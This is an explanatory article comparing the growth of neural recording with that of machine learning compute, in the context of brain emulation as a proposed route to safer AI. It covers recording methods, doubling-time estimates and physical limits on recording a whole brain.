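# Projections comparing neural data growth with machine learning compute growth

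## What is being compared and why the order matters

Neural recording measures activity in a living brain over time. Neuroscientists use recordings to study how animals see, move and remember, and engineers use them to let paralysed people steer a computer cursor. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing harm, hope that enough recordings from human brains could let them build an AI model that works like a person, which people might have better reason to trust than a conventionally trained model.

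Meanwhile, developers are training conventional models with more and more compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Many forecasters expect this to lead to transformative AI, which would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do and have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Brain data is growing too, and the hope for a human-derived model depends on whether there will be enough of it before conventional training produces transformative AI.

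### The safety motive

The older version of the hope concerns whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of an entire brain at a chosen level of detail. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, revisits three reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 for considering emulation a safer path to human-level AI. First, people have long experience of other people, so they could anticipate what an emulated person would do. Second, an emulation would start out with human motives and values, so nobody would have to write them down. Third, the work would need so much scanning and recording hardware that the world would have advance warning.

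Mineault and colleagues find a flaw in each of these arguments. An emulation that runs much faster than a human may be hard to anticipate after all. Human motives include aggression and the wish for power. Early, coarse emulations might speed up work on the next ones, so that the last steps come suddenly. They respond to these objections that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternative, not absolutely safe. That is a reasonable standard, but it makes the argument depend on timing, because the alternative is whatever AI would otherwise arrive first.

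The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, convened about thirty researchers for its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*. The workshop's report presents a strategy of speeding up emulation, as the safer technology, so that human-like software exists in time to lessen the danger from other AI. The report names three conditions for this to work, the first two of which concern timing: that the time left before human-level AI is not "ultra-short", that a concerted effort could bring emulation forward by a large margin, and that doing so would not create new dangers.

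If transformative AI comes ten years before the first human-derived model, conventional systems would do most intellectual work, including AI research, during those ten years. The human-derived model would then be unnecessary for this purpose if those systems turned out safe, and too late to prevent the harm if they didn't. The main exception is a world that stops or slows conventional AI by agreement. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that most of the value of investing in emulation now lies in this case, where a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature, but judges the case unlikely.

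*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the effort could also backfire, because full emulation requires partial emulations first, and builders of conventional AI would use them. Participants at the 2023 workshop had the same worry. If they are right, the two curves are not independent, and money spent on the neural side also brings the AI date closer. Even sympathetic researchers have become less sure of the motive for the work. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Maximilian Schons says he took up the subject mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, but that the speed of AI development has since made him doubt that reasoning.

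### What each way of recording sees and misses

No existing method records every neuron in a human brain, and the methods fail in different ways. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) compares them in detail.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. It takes 250 to more than 1,000 samples per second, can run for days and needs no surgery. But the skull blurs the signal, so each electrode picks up the summed activity of millions of neurons and EEG can't resolve much detail finer than a centimetre. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans the whole head and tracks oxygen in the blood, which follows neural activity after a delay. At a resolution of one millimetre, each point in the image averages tens of thousands of neurons. The blood response takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, long enough for someone to hear more than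 twenty words of speech.

Recording individual neurons currently requires opening the skull. Electrode arrays, which are sets of implanted contacts, pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons. They sample 10,000 to 50,000 times a second and record each impulse, or spike, as it happens. Schons compares them to microphones dangling over a conference room, each of which picks up the people closest to it. The Utah array, for years the standard device in human research, has 96 contacts and usually yields well under 150 distinguishable neurons, though it can keep working for years. Neuropixels, a thin silicon probe with hundreds of contacts, has recorded about 100 neurons at once from a single insertion in patients undergoing brain surgery, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Covering a whole brain this way would require inserting probes throughout it.

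Calcium imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of a needle-like probe. Researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rushes into the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and then film the glow through a window in the skull. They have recorded about a million neurons at once this way in the cortex of a mouse with its head clamped in place, but only about a thousand in mice that move freely. The protein also responds slowly. GCaMP7f, a widely used version, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and about 150 to lose half of it again, so the signals from spikes in quick succession overlap. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits the usual two-photon microscopes to the top 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres.

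Zanichelli and colleagues consider single-neuron optical recording not viable in humans at present, because it needs both the genetic change and the window. The largest recordings come from this method, while the methods that do work in humans either combine the signals of many neurons or record only about a hundred. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that the best recordings have covered about 80% of neurons in the larval zebrafish, 2% in the mouse and roughly zero in humans.

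### Simulation, emulation and the low-fidelity kind

How much of this data a human-derived model needs depends on the type of model. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction from the first roadmap for brain emulation, written by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce its internal workings. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

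Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different inner workings could have produced the same pages. In this terminology, today's chatbots are simulations, and Schons's guide describes them as very successful ones.

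The bar for an emulation is high. Schons asks for a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, different cell types, connections that grow and disappear, the chemical systems that adjust neural activity, and a virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

A *low-fidelity emulation* is a machine learning model trained on a person's neural recordings and behaviour to think and act like that person, without copying the brain's wiring. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists it among the main options that some sixty researchers and funders discussed in Berkeley, and gives as one advantage that it could use the same training methods as current AI. Mitelut's *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading* says it may be achievable sooner than recording all of an animal's neurons. One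 proposal from the 2023 workshop, estimated to cost about $10 million, was to record video and audio of a mouse's entire life, fit an artificial neural network to the data, and then test whether the network responds to new tasks as the two-year-old mouse does.

The name "low-fidelity emulation" is a little misleading, because by the definitions above it is mostly a simulation, with whatever internal structure training produces. It differs from the diary model in using neural recordings, which capture some of the inner activity that a diary leaves out. Mineault and colleagues, who call a closely related idea an "embodied digital twin", say its value for safety depends on the assumption that brain data narrow down the possible models more than behaviour alone does, and narrow them toward the safe ones. They consider this assumption hard to evaluate. If it is false, a model trained on a person's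 words and actions would be just as good, and the growth of neural recording would not affect AI safety by this route. If it is only partly true, the model may still fail as the diary model does, in situations unlike those it was trained on. Rao's table of risks lists both this problem and a lack of data.

The two kinds of emulation also draw on different material. Whole brain emulation rests mainly on a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers chemically fix a brain after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. They still need recordings from living brains, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how quickly a neuron responds, and because they have to check the finished model against real activity. For mammals, however, Zanichelli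 and colleagues expect recordings to stay so sparse that modellers will have to infer most of these responses from structure and from chemical labels in the tissue. One advantage of using preserved tissue is that laboratories can image it for years, on many microscopes at once.

Without recordings from living brains, a low-fidelity emulation can be built only from behavioural data. The growth of neural recording therefore matters most for this route, while whole brain emulation depends more on how cheaply laboratories can map dead tissue.

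### The units

The simplest measure of progress is the number of neurons recorded at once, which is about 100 for a Neuropixels probe in a patient and about a million for calcium imaging in a mouse.

That comparison overstates the microscope's advantage, because the microscope records each neuron only a few times a second. *Recording bandwidth* corrects for this by multiplying the number of neurons recorded at once by the useful samples per second from each. Zanichelli and colleagues cap the rate at 200 per second, so an electrode that samples 30,000 times a second is counted at 200. The probe then records 100 × 200 = 20,000 samples per second. The microscope, at 6 to 10 images per second, records 6 to 10 million. Its advantage falls from 10,000 times to between 300 and 500 times. By the same measure, the whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would produce 14 billion samples per second,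 and the human brain, with 86 billion, about 17 trillion.

Bandwidth figures need some care because sources give different sampling rates for recordings of a million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues mention about 1 image per second in one place and 6 to 10 in another, while Schons's essay gives 20. Schons also writes that data rates have risen a thousandfold in forty years, from five cells at 200 samples per second. His own figures imply a 20,000-fold rise, whereas a thousandfold rise would fit the rate of 1 per second.

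Neither measure accounts for how long a recording lasts. A *neuron-hour* is one neuron recorded for one hour, so 100 neurons recorded for 15 minutes make 25 neuron-hours. Mineault and colleagues counted roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals in public archives. A microscope that follows a million neurons would match that total in about 3.3 hours, so the stock could grow quickly. But the unit is crude, because it counts a thousand neurons recorded for one hour the same as one neuron recorded for a thousand hours, though a model could learn very different things from them.

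The other side of the comparison is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to build a model. A chip running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day, and a thousand such chips do about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a hundred days. Estimates of the hardware needed to run a brain emulation are usually given as a rate, in operations per second, so they can't be compared directly with training totals.

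### From a gap to a date

Comparing the steepness of the two curves on one chart would be misleading because they measure different kinds of things. The neural curve is a series of records, each set by the best laboratory of its day, usually in an animal and often by giving up speed or duration. A new record does not mean that other laboratories can do the same, or that the world's stock of human data has grown. Training compute is an industrial input, which a company can double by buying more chips or running them longer. Nobody can say how many neuron-hours are equivalent to one FLOP, either.

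What the two curves do share is a time axis. Each has a goal, and each reaches it, if at all, at some date. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the doubling time is enough to turn the remaining gap into years. After *t* years the quantity has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup>, where *D* is the doubling time. Setting that factor equal to the ratio of what is needed to what exists now, and solving for *t*, gives:

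years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(needed / present)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Going from one million neurons to the 70 million in a mouse brain is a 70-fold increase, or 6.1 doublings. The table shows the results for three gaps and two round doubling times, which are close to those Mineault and colleagues measured for calcium imaging and electrodes.

| Gap in neurons recorded at once | Doublings | Years if doubling takes 2 years | Years if doubling takes 5 years |
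|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse record (1 million) to whole mouse brain (70 million) | 6.1 | 12 | 31 |
| Mouse record (1 million) to whole human brain (86 billion) | 16.4 | 33 | 82 |
| One probe in a patient (100) to whole human brain (86 billion) | 29.7 | 59 | 148 |

Which quantity reaches its target first depends on how far it has to grow as well as how fast. A quantity that doubles every six months but needs twenty more doublings will take ten years, while one that doubles every five years and needs only one more will take five. The neural route could in principle come first despite slow growth, if its target were close enough. The size of the data requirement matters so much because a low-fidelity emulation might need far fewer neurons than the whole brain.

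An error in that requirement also shifts the projected date more for the slower curve. A tenfold error adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by less than two years if each doubling takes six months, and by almost seventeen years if each takes five years.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant until the goal is reached, which is doubtful for recording. The table's first row puts a complete recording of a mouse brain 12 to 31 years away. Schons's guide, which takes the physical obstacles into account, suggests late this century, if it happens at all.

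## How fast the number of neurons recorded at once has grown

The doubling times of two and five years in the table above are rounded from estimates that neuroscientists have been revising since 2011. That year, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published a short paper on what larger recordings would mean for data analysis. They reviewed 56 studies from the 1950s onwards and found that the number of neurons laboratories could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years (±0.4).

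### The 2011 trend

Stevenson and Kording plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. A quantity that grows by the same percentage each year forms a straight line on such a scale:

log<sub>2</sub> *N* = *a* + *t* / *D*

Here *N* is the number of neurons recorded at once, *t* is the year, *D* is the doubling time, and *a* is a constant that sets the height of the line. Fitting the line means choosing *a* and *D* so that it passes as close as possible to the points. A doubling time of 7.4 years means growth of about 10% a year, or a tenfold increase in almost 25 years. Under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a tenfold increase takes less than seven years.

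Musacchio recounts in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that Stevenson and Kording also expected physiologists to record about 1,000 neurons at once within some 15 years if the trend continued. Fifteen years is two doublings, so the forecast implies about 250 neurons in 2011. This fits the earlier trend, since going from one neuron to 250 takes eight doublings, or 59 years, which leads back to 1952, about when their data begin.

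Going from 250 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take another 28.4 doublings, or 210 years at the same pace. The 0.4-year uncertainty in the doubling time shifts that estimate by 11 years in either direction. Stevenson and Kording brought up the whole human brain as a thought experiment. They granted that the extrapolation was absurd, but noted that similar extrapolations in computing had once sounded absurd too. They also listed reasons growth might stop, including tissue damage and the difficulty of telling neighbouring cells apart.

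They mainly wanted to know what the extra neurons would be good for, so they tested how well a model could predict one neuron's spikes. Recording more neurons did not help a model that used only outside variables, such as the direction of a movement. When the model also used the activity of the other recorded neurons, its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of their number. Each doubling therefore improved accuracy by about the same amount, so exponential growth in recording produced only steady progress in prediction. They expected this improvement to level off once a recording captured most of the cells that influence a given neuron.

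### How the 1,000-neuron forecast turned out

The forecast came true early. In December 2016 Jason Chung, a graduate student, began an 18-hour operation to implant more than 1,000 electrodes in a rat's brain, which would let him record hundreds of neurons at once, according to the Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* (2017). By 2024 laboratories could record about 1,000 cells at once "almost routinely", in many brain areas and species, according to the review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues put the record for electrodes at several thousand neurons.

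Neuropixels probes made much of this growth possible. Nine of the ten electrode studies with the most neurons, as listed by Mineault and colleagues, used multi-shank versions of the probe. Musacchio judges that the forecast "largely held", which slightly understates its success, since the electrode record passed 1,000 neurons before the fifteen years were up. Stevenson and Kording had also suggested that calcium imaging could reach that number, and microscopes have since recorded far more.

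These are recordings from animals. Adam Piore reported in *MIT Technology Review* that by the mid-2010s, teams had recorded 200 to 300 neurons at once in human volunteers, and a group at Duke University had recorded about 500 in monkeys.

Kording told Piore that "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's law die", because at that pace they would all be dead before anyone recorded even part of a mouse brain. Piore was writing about DARPA, the research agency of the US military, which was about to spend $60 million on technology to beat the trend and record a million neurons at once within four years. Going from 500 neurons to a million takes 11 doublings, or 81 years at the 2011 rate. Doing it in four years would have required a doubling every four and a half months.

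DARPA wanted to record the spikes themselves as they occur, so calcium imaging did not count. By that standard, laboratories are still far from recording a million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report tens of thousands for voltage imaging, which films proteins that respond directly to a cell's voltage, and fewer for electrodes. Growth in electrode recordings did speed up somewhat, however. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a rise from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. If that rise was about tenfold, the number doubled every 5.1 years on average.

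### Why later estimates are shorter

Stevenson maintains his list of electrode recordings since about 1950 on a web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. The page gives a doubling time of about seven years, although Mineault and colleagues report that Stevenson has shortened his estimate to six. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), a proposal to predict neural activity from preserved tissue, still cites the seven-year figure to argue that the number of neurons recorded at once is growing too slowly.

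Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) added optical recordings to the data in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*. They concluded that the 7.4-year prediction had been "borne out" for electrodes and that calcium imaging had grown faster. But their chart extends the 2011 line and shows the newer studies alongside it, without fitting a new line to the electrode data. Over ten years, a doubling time of 7.4 years gives 2.6-fold growth and one of five years gives fourfold growth. That difference is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart that spans seven decades.

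Urai and colleagues released their data, and Patrick Mineault used it the same year to refit the electrode trend. His first attempt gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. He used a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, instead of the usual straight-line fit. Most of the difference in results comes from how the two methods weight small and large studies.

A straight-line fit to the logarithms penalizes an error of a factor of two equally whether a study recorded ten neurons or a thousand. In a Poisson model, counts typically differ from their expected value by about its square root. That is about 3 neurons (30%) when the expected count is 10, and about 32 (3%) when it is 1,000. As a result, the best-fitting Poisson curve stays very close to the large, recent studies and can be far off, in percentage terms, for the small, early ones.

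Both methods would give about the same doubling time if growth had been steady, but they disagree when growth has sped up. Suppose there were only three studies, which recorded 1 neuron at the start, 10 after 30 years and 1,000 after 60 years. The number doubled every 9 years in the first 30 years and every 4.5 years in the next 30. A straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 6.0 years, which is the average over the whole period. A Poisson fit gives 4.7 years, which is close to the recent pace.

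The recent pace is usually more relevant to a forecast, which favors the shorter estimate. But the number of neurons recorded varies much more between studies than a Poisson model assumes, because one laboratory may record ten times as many as another in the same year. One or two very large studies can then shift the fitted curve substantially. Mineault found that the Poisson model fitted the imaging data badly for this reason, so he switched to a negative binomial model, which allows for wider scatter and so gives the largest studies less influence. He got a doubling time of a little under two years.

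Mineault also fitted a curve in which the doubling time shrinks, after the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini asked why growth should be a straight line. In this model, electrode recordings were doubling every 3.6 years by 2021 and would typically reach a million neurons by 2045. The 95% interval for that doubling time is 3.5 to 3.7 years, assuming this kind of curve is the right one. The estimate for electrodes varies far more between models, from 3.6 to 7.4 years. Stevenson redid the analysis with slightly different models and found 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

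The most recent fit, by Mineault and colleagues in 2024, returned to a straight line through the logarithms but used only recordings made after 1990. They used a language model to search for relevant papers and added these to the existing databases. The estimated doubling times were 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 years. Leaving out the slow early decades shortens the electrode estimate without assuming that growth will keep accelerating.

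| Estimate | Recordings | Method | Doubling time (years) | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | Electrodes, since the 1950s | Straight line through logarithms | 7.4 | 74 |
| Stevenson's later update | Electrodes | Updated list of recordings | 6 | 60 |
| Mineault, 2021 | Electrodes | Poisson regression | 4.5 | 45 |
| Mineault, 2021 | Electrodes | Accelerating growth | 3.6 and shrinking | Under 36 |
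| Stevenson's reply, 2021 | Electrodes | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 | 45 to 56 |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | Electrodes, after 1990 | Straight line through logarithms | 5.2 | 52 |
| Mineault, 2021 | Imaging | Negative binomial regression | Just under 2 | Just under 20 |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | Imaging, after 1990 | Straight line through logarithms | 1.6 | 16 |

For electrodes, the best-supported doubling time is about five years. The 2024 fit, Stevenson's reply and the roughly tenfold rise since 2008 all support it. The accelerating curve has less evidence behind it, and using it changes long forecasts considerably. Mineault and colleagues now expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be commonplace in 2035. Reaching a million would take another 6.6 doublings. At 5.2 years each, that would take until about 2070, some 25 years later than the accelerating curve suggested.

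### The million-neuron record in mice

Imaging has the steeper trend, but its record, about a million neurons in mouse cortex, dates from 2021. A team led by Demas set it using light beads microscopy, which scans many depths of tissue in quick succession. Chen and Pesaran (2021) report in *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience* that the microscope scanned a block of tissue about 5.4 by 6 millimetres across and half a millimetre deep roughly twice a second.

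Surveys since 2021 have not listed a recording larger than that year's, which captured about one million neurons. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues still called light beads microscopy the state of the art, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* described optical methods as approaching a million neurons. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues again reported the mouse record as about one million. If the record had doubled every 1.6 years from 2021, it would have reached five to six million by then.

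A stalled record does not necessarily contradict the fitted trend. Mineault and colleagues predict that imaging will reach 10 million neurons in 2035, ten times the 2021 record. That is one doubling every 4.2 years, much slower than their fitted rate of one every 1.6 years, probably because their line passes through the middle of the published studies. Counting back from 10 million at the fitted rate puts the line at about 23,000 neurons in 2021, when the record was more than 40 times that. Ordinary laboratories can therefore keep the fitted trend going for years by catching up, even if the record does not move.

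The projected date of the first complete recording of a mouse brain depends on whether the electrode or the imaging trend is extrapolated. Zanichelli and colleagues call getting from one million to 100 million neurons a key challenge for the coming decade, which would require a doubling every 18 months. Urai and colleagues expected whole-brain recordings in mice 20 to 100 years after 2021. The late end of that range roughly matches the electrode trend, which starts from 3,000 neurons, doubles every 7.4 years, and would take 107 years to reach 70 million. The early end requires the number of neurons recorded by imaging to keep growing quickly.

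Microscope builders may also turn to goals other than recording more neurons. Chen and Pesaran explain that any imaging method has to trade speed against the area and depth it covers. Mineault and colleagues expect laboratories to work on cleaner signals rather than higher counts as imaging approaches whole-brain coverage. Signal quality varies widely between microscopes but is more or less constant for electrodes. A chart of neuron counts leaves out both speed and signal quality, so a better recording of the same million cells would not appear on it as progress.

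### Growth in recording bandwidth

Recording bandwidth partly solves this problem, because it also depends on how fast the instrument samples each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated bandwidth from Urai and colleagues' data, capping the rate at 200 samples per second. They found that the bandwidth of the best recordings had grown about a hundredfold since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.6 years over the 17 years to 2025.

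The doubling time is only as precise as the figure "about a hundredfold". It would be 3.0 years if the true increase was fiftyfold and 2.2 years if it was two-hundredfold.

The figure also mixes two kinds of instrument. Suppose the best electrode recording in 2008 had 300 neurons, each sampled 200 times per second, for a total of 60,000 samples per second. A microscope that films a million neurons six times a second collects 6 million samples per second, a hundred times more. But if electrodes alone went from 300 neurons to 3,000, they improved only tenfold. On these numbers, half of the doublings since 2008 come from comparing electrodes at the start with a microscope at the end. Laboratories can't repeat that switch, so a forecast that continues the 2.6-year trend assumes that some other new method will bring a similar gain.

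The amount of data recorded also depends on the frame rate. At the 2021 recording's two images per second, a million neurons produce only 2 million samples per second. That is a 33-fold increase on the same starting point, with a doubling time of 3.4 years. Voltage imaging now reaches a similar bandwidth with far fewer cells, because 20,000 neurons sampled 200 times per second produce 4 million samples per second. So far laboratories have done this only in larval zebrafish, which are transparent, and only for short periods.

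The goal is also further away when measured by bandwidth instead of neuron count alone. A microscope that collects 6 million samples per second is 11.2 doublings short of the 14 billion per second needed for a whole mouse brain, compared with 6.1 doublings by neuron count. At 2.6 years per doubling, 11.2 doublings would take 29 years.

The slower electrode trend applies to recordings from people, since optical recording of single neurons is not yet viable in humans. Its doubling time is about five years for both neuron count and bandwidth, because electrodes already exceed the cap on sampling rate and can raise their bandwidth only by recording more neurons.

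### A published extrapolation and its arithmetic

Some forecasts in discussions of AI safety still use the 2011 doubling time. In a comment on a forum post about neurotechnology for AI alignment, Sumner Norman started from 10,000 neurons, which he called optimistic, and applied the 7.4-year doubling time. Using about 100 million neurons for the mouse brain and 100 billion for the human brain, he projected complete recordings by 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for humans.

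His inputs give much later dates. Taking 2023 as the starting year:

- Mouse: 100 million / 10,000 = 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. At 7.4 years each, that is 98 years, or about 2120.
- Human: 100 billion / 10,000 = 10 million, which is 23.3 doublings. At 7.4 years each, that is 172 years, or about 2195.

From the same start, the number of neurons recorded at once would have to double every 3.5 years to reach the human brain in 2104. That rate is close to Mineault's estimate with accelerating growth, but Norman can't have used it, because it would put the mouse brain at about 2070. Reaching the mouse brain by 2030 would require doubling roughly every six months.

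The two dates suggest that the mistake is in the first step of the calculation, from 10,000 neurons to the mouse brain, which allows time for only one doubling instead of 13. At Norman's rate, 10,000 neurons would have grown to about 20,000 by 2030. The second step, from the mouse brain to the human brain, is right. It requires ten doublings, which take 74 years at 7.4 years each, and the dates are 74 years apart.

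The correction supports his argument that electrodes improve too slowly, and damage too much tissue, to reach the whole brain. The newer growth estimates don't support the earlier dates either. With a doubling time of 5.2 years and the same optimistic starting point, the projection reaches the whole mouse brain in about 2092 and the whole human brain in about 2144.

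## Physical limits on recording from a whole human brain

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot assumes that each doubling will be as achievable as the last. Recording more neurons has usually meant putting more metal, light or electronics into a brain of fixed size, so the brain itself should eventually limit growth. This limit is hard to see in past data because most experiments have stayed far below it. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) cites one experiment with 96 electrodes in a rat, which displaced less than 0.1% of the brain's volume, and one with 704 electrodes in a macaque, which displaced less than 0.01%.

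In their paper, Marblestone and colleagues, including Konrad Kording, work out what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain, which they estimate has 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. They assume that a recording must sample each neuron 1,000 times a second, displace at most 1% of the brain and warm it by at most 2 °C. They call these assumptions first approximations. The 1% figure is a guess, since nobody has established how much inserted material a brain tolerates.

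### Fitting the electrodes in

An electrode detects spikes only from nearby neurons. The voltage drops to about a third of its value with every 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of distance, until it disappears into the background noise. The greatest distance at which an electrode can detect a spike is therefore:

distance = 28 µm × ln(signal beside the cell / noise)

With today's best ratio of about 100, the distance is 130 micrometres. An electrode with a ratio ten times better would reach only 190.

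If each electrode can record neurons up to 130 micrometres away, about 130,000 electrodes would cover the mouse brain. But each would have some 800 neurons in range, and software would have to work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that one electrode's signal carries enough information to separate at most about 100 neurons, and that existing software could separate perhaps 10. The mouse brain would need 750,000 electrodes at 100 neurons each, or 7.5 million at 10. If each of the 7.5 million had its own wire to the surface, the wires could be no more than 0.4 micrometres thick to stay within 1% of the brain's volume. Chipmaking methods can produce structures that small, so Marblestone and colleagues conclude that volume alone probably does not rule out recording the whole mouse brain.

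*Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* (Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues, 2019) argues from the strength of materials, signal quality, heat and the space between cells that engineers should be able to build rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. UC San Diego's *Wired to Think* describes the design as a grid of very thin diamond needles, each with many contacts along its sides, and says the team considered it feasible for rodents and small primates. The claim covers only the cortex, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains more than half of all neurons in both mice and humans. The 2019 paper also says that recording from the brainstem and spinal cord of moving animals will require better flexible electrodes.

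The most detailed case against such designs is that the needles would be hard to insert. Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, find that a needle thinner than about 5 micrometres buckles when pushed into the cortex. They are also less optimistic about spike sorting, because recent studies usually separate no more than about three neurons per electrode. At that yield, needles with one electrode each would have to be 0.6 micrometres thick to stay within 1% of the volume. Stiffness scales with the fourth power of thickness, so such a needle would be about 5,000 times less stiff than a 5-micrometre one.

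With 50 contacts on each needle, the needles could be up to 4.6 micrometres thick, which is close to the thinnest that can be inserted. But the array would need about 600 needles per cubic millimetre, and no straight path through the cortex avoids every capillary. In rats, a row of sixteen carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, caused a measurable tissue reaction. Kaszás and colleagues therefore consider it highly unlikely that thousands of rigid needles could record most neurons. Kleinfeld and colleagues may be right that such an array can be built, but nobody has shown that a cortex would work normally with one inside it.

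Soft threads irritate the tissue less but are too floppy to insert alone, so surgeons attach each one to a stiff wire, push both in and pull the wire out. The densest recording Kaszás and colleagues found used 64 such threads in a mouse's visual cortex. It picked up 987 neurons in one cubic millimetre, about 1% of those present, and the insertion destroyed at least 4% of the tissue. Inserting 600 threads with the same wires would destroy almost 40%.

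### The butcher number

The *butcher number*, a term credited to the neuroscientist Markus Meister, is the number of neurons a device destroys for each neuron it records. The forum comment whose dates were corrected above gives about 200 for a Utah array and 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe.

Kaszás and colleagues calculated the butcher number for about thirty devices by multiplying the volume of damaged tissue by the density of neurons, then dividing by the number of neurons recorded. In one patient study, a 96-needle Utah array took up 0.92 cubic millimetres of cortex, which would hold about 23,000 neurons. It recorded 80 neurons, which gives a butcher number of 288. Similar arrays in other patients had numbers between 188 and 290. Neuropixels probes had numbers of 6.5 and 8.7 in patients and 4.6 in an animal study, so the figure of 2.5 looks optimistic. To reach it, the probe in the animal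 study would have had to record about 370 neurons instead of 200. The best carbon fibres and soft threads had numbers of about 1.5.

These scores cover only damage during insertion. Most neurons up to 100 micrometres from a rigid probe can die later as scar tissue forms.

If recording devices destroy *B* neurons for each one they record, and that ratio stays the same as more devices are implanted, they can record at most 1 / (1 + *B*) of a brain's neurons. Reaching that limit would mean destroying every neuron that isn't recorded.

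| Butcher number | Largest share recorded | Neurons recorded in a human brain | Neurons destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (Utah array) | 0.5% | 430 million | 86 billion |
| 2.5 (Neuropixels, optimistic figure) | 29% | 25 billion | 61 billion |
| 0.05 (target set by Kaszás and colleagues) | 95% | 82 billion | 4 billion |

The brain would stop working long before the first two rows were complete. Every existing design misses the target in the third row by more than a factor of thirty.

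The butcher number is much less of an obstacle to a partial recording. Recording a million neurons at a butcher number of 2.5 would destroy 2.5 million, or 0.003% of the brain's neurons, and at 200 it would destroy 0.2%. This damage rules out a complete recording with today's electrodes, but not necessarily collecting as much data as a low-fidelity emulation might need.

### Heat and data

Electronics inside the brain produce heat, which the blood must carry away. By balancing heat production against heat removal, Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain can absorb about 40 milliwatts before it warms by 2 °C. That is a little under three times the 15 milliwatts the brain itself uses.

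Amplifying the signals of 7.5 million electrodes would take about 500 milliwatts in theory, and six to ten times as much with real circuits. Processing and transmitting the data would take additional power. Chips like those in contactless tags would use about 8 watts in total, 200 times the limit. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that embedded electronics would have to become at least 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. They did not expect ordinary progress in chips to achieve this, because the supply voltage had stayed at about 1 volt since around 2005 and lowering it would save a factor of ten at most. Engineers can avoid the heat by keeping the amplifiers outside the skull, but then every electrode needs a wire.

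The data rate is less of a problem. Recording one bit per mouse neuron per millisecond would produce 75 gigabits per second. Radio is poorly suited to sending this much data from inside the brain. The wavelength at 10 gigahertz is about 3 centimetres, longer than the mouse brain, so thousands of small transmitters would interfere with one another. Cables work much better. *The Argo* (Sahasrabuddhe, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with 65,536 channels that streams up to 26 gigabits per second to disk.

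A test in rats used at most 1,300 wires in the cortex and detected 791 neurons. The electronics could have handled fifty times as many wires, so the number of neurons detected in this experiment depended on the wires implanted in the brain, not on the capacity to carry the data out.

### Recording from a distance

Recording with light, magnetic fields or sound could avoid the damage, because no device has to reach each neuron. But all three lose detail or strength as they pass through tissue.

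Visible and near-infrared light scatters after 25 to 200 micrometres in the brain, which blurs images taken from more than a few hundred micrometres deep. Two-photon microscopes can image deeper by using infrared light, which scatters less, and by making only one small spot glow at a time, so all the light they collect comes from that spot. This has worked at depths of just over a millimetre.

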